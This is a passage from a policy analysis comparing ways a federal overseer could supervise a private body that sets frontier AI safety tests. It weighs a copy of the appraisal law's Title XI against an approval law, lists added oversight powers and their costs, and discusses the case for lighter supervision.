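| Copy of Title XI | Hold a hearing | Weeks | Board members can decline to attend |
| Copy of Title XI | Withhold a grant | Until the next award | Developers can replace the money |
| Copy of Title XI | Report to Congress | By 15 June 2028 in the annual report | Congress can do nothing |
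| Approval law | Refuse the change | By 15 April 2027, or 27 October after a full review | A court, or a president who replaces the agency's head |
| Approval law | Amend the rule | Months, including public comment | A court, or the president |
| Approval law | Issue a temporary emergency rule | The same day, for up to 45 days | A court, or the president |

Under an AI law copied from Title XI, developers could stop testing "similar" models on 1 April even if the overseer strongly objected. A grant the size of the Foundation's in 2025 would be 0.3 percent of a $100 million budget. The overseer could write to Congress well before the annual report was due, but if the board refused to restore the test, only a new law could do so.

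Even modest changes to Title XI can take years. The House bill *H. R. 3619* (2019) would have let the Subcommittee adjust the fees of appraisal management companies and register trainees. The House passed a version of it, the Appraisal Fee Transparency Act of 2019, but similar provisions did not become law until July 2026, as part of the housing act. Congress would probably act faster after a biological attack, but the test is meant to prevent one.

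Under the approval law, the original test would stay in force while the agency considered the change. The agency could refuse the exemption, or narrow it so that the outside laboratory decided whether two models were similar. If the exemption had already taken effect and a new model turned out to be far more dangerous than its predecessor, the agency could restore the test through an emergency rule while it prepared a permanent rule.

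The president might support the exemption and press the agency to approve it. The public could then end up with the same weak rule as under the copy of Title XI. But the agency would have to publish its reasons, and opponents could challenge them in court.

Approval works less well when the board wants to make a rule stricter. Suppose every new model passes the old biological test and the board votes for a harder one. A full review could delay the harder test until 27 October, by which time developers might have released several models. Under the copy of Title XI, the board could introduce the test within days.

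The deadlines could therefore depend on whether a change makes a rule stricter or weaker. The agency might have 14 days to approve a stricter rule temporarily, while a proposal for a weaker rule would lapse if the agency did not approve it in time. This would keep a public official in charge of every binding change. The distinction would be hard to apply when the board replaced one test with another and experts disagreed about which was stricter, so the agency should decide.

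### What the overseer would need

Each power missing from Title XI would bring its own cost:

| Added power | What the overseer could do with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse rules | Keep a test that the board wants to weaken | Delay for good rules as well as bad ones |
| Order a rule by a deadline | Make the board replace an outdated test | Hurried work on difficult questions |
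| Amend or write rules | Narrow an exemption, or act if the board will not | Political control of technical decisions |
| Make temporary emergency rules | Restore a test immediately | Officials may exaggerate the emergency |
| Demand papers and attend closed meetings | Find out why the board changed a rule | More people who could leak secrets |
| Veto board candidates | Reject someone with a serious conflict of interest | Officials may reject their critics |
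| Approve the budget | Stop the board from starving its testers | Indirect control over everything the body does |
| Punish or replace the private body | Respond to repeated failures | Disruption while a successor takes over |

Thomas's proposal includes most of these powers. The proposed supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, which combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite one. This would give the industry a reason to keep working after producing the legal minimum.

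To limit political interference, Thomas would let the supervisor change rules only on subjects listed in the law, and would require it to give reasons and face court review. These limits would help against an official who wanted to add an unrelated political condition to a safety test, but less against one who claimed a technical reason for weakening the test, because judges often know less about AI than the agency does.

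The board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. Developers would elect the industry members. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. After that, only the board could remove the member. This rule would protect experts from a president who disliked their findings, but it would also reproduce part of the problem Chopra saw at the Foundation, where the people in charge answer mainly to each other. One compromise would be to let the supervisor ask a court to remove a member for serious misconduct.

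The overseer would also need people who could judge the board's work. Ten engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year each would cost more than the Subcommittee's revenue in 2025. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. The agency could hire outside reviewers for particular rules, but many of the best would have worked for the developers. An agency without enough good reviewers might approve whatever the board sent it, or refuse changes it did not understand.

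### The case for a lighter overseer

These drawbacks are the best argument for light supervision. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rule-making. If officials had to approve every new test question and scoring method, testers could spend much of the year using tests that no longer measured anything useful. A weaker overseer also gives politicians fewer ways to control the results.

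The appraisal record partly supports this argument. Between 2022 and 2024, the Subcommittee could not order reforms, but its hearings and letters helped bring some about. A small staff and a public hearing cost much less than a second group of AI engineers.

Still, that pressure took years, and other agencies were also applying it. A flawed appraisal rule does damage gradually, across many loans, whereas releasing one dangerous model could cause a disaster. The same newspaper had earlier published an article attacking self-regulatory organisations as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", and light supervision would do little to answer that complaint.

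The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described a more promising division of responsibilities. The private body would update its evaluation methods nearly as fast as AI develops. A federal agency would approve or review only the most consequential standards and would have final authority over decisions that could keep a model off the market.

The hard part would be deciding which changes were consequential. In the biological example, the board could describe its exemption as a routine change to testing procedure. To prevent this, the law could require the board to send every change to the agency, which would have ten working days to select any of them for full approval. Most new questions and scoring methods would then take effect quickly under standards the agency had already approved. The exemption would have to wait for full approval, because it would let developers release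 models that no outsider had tested.
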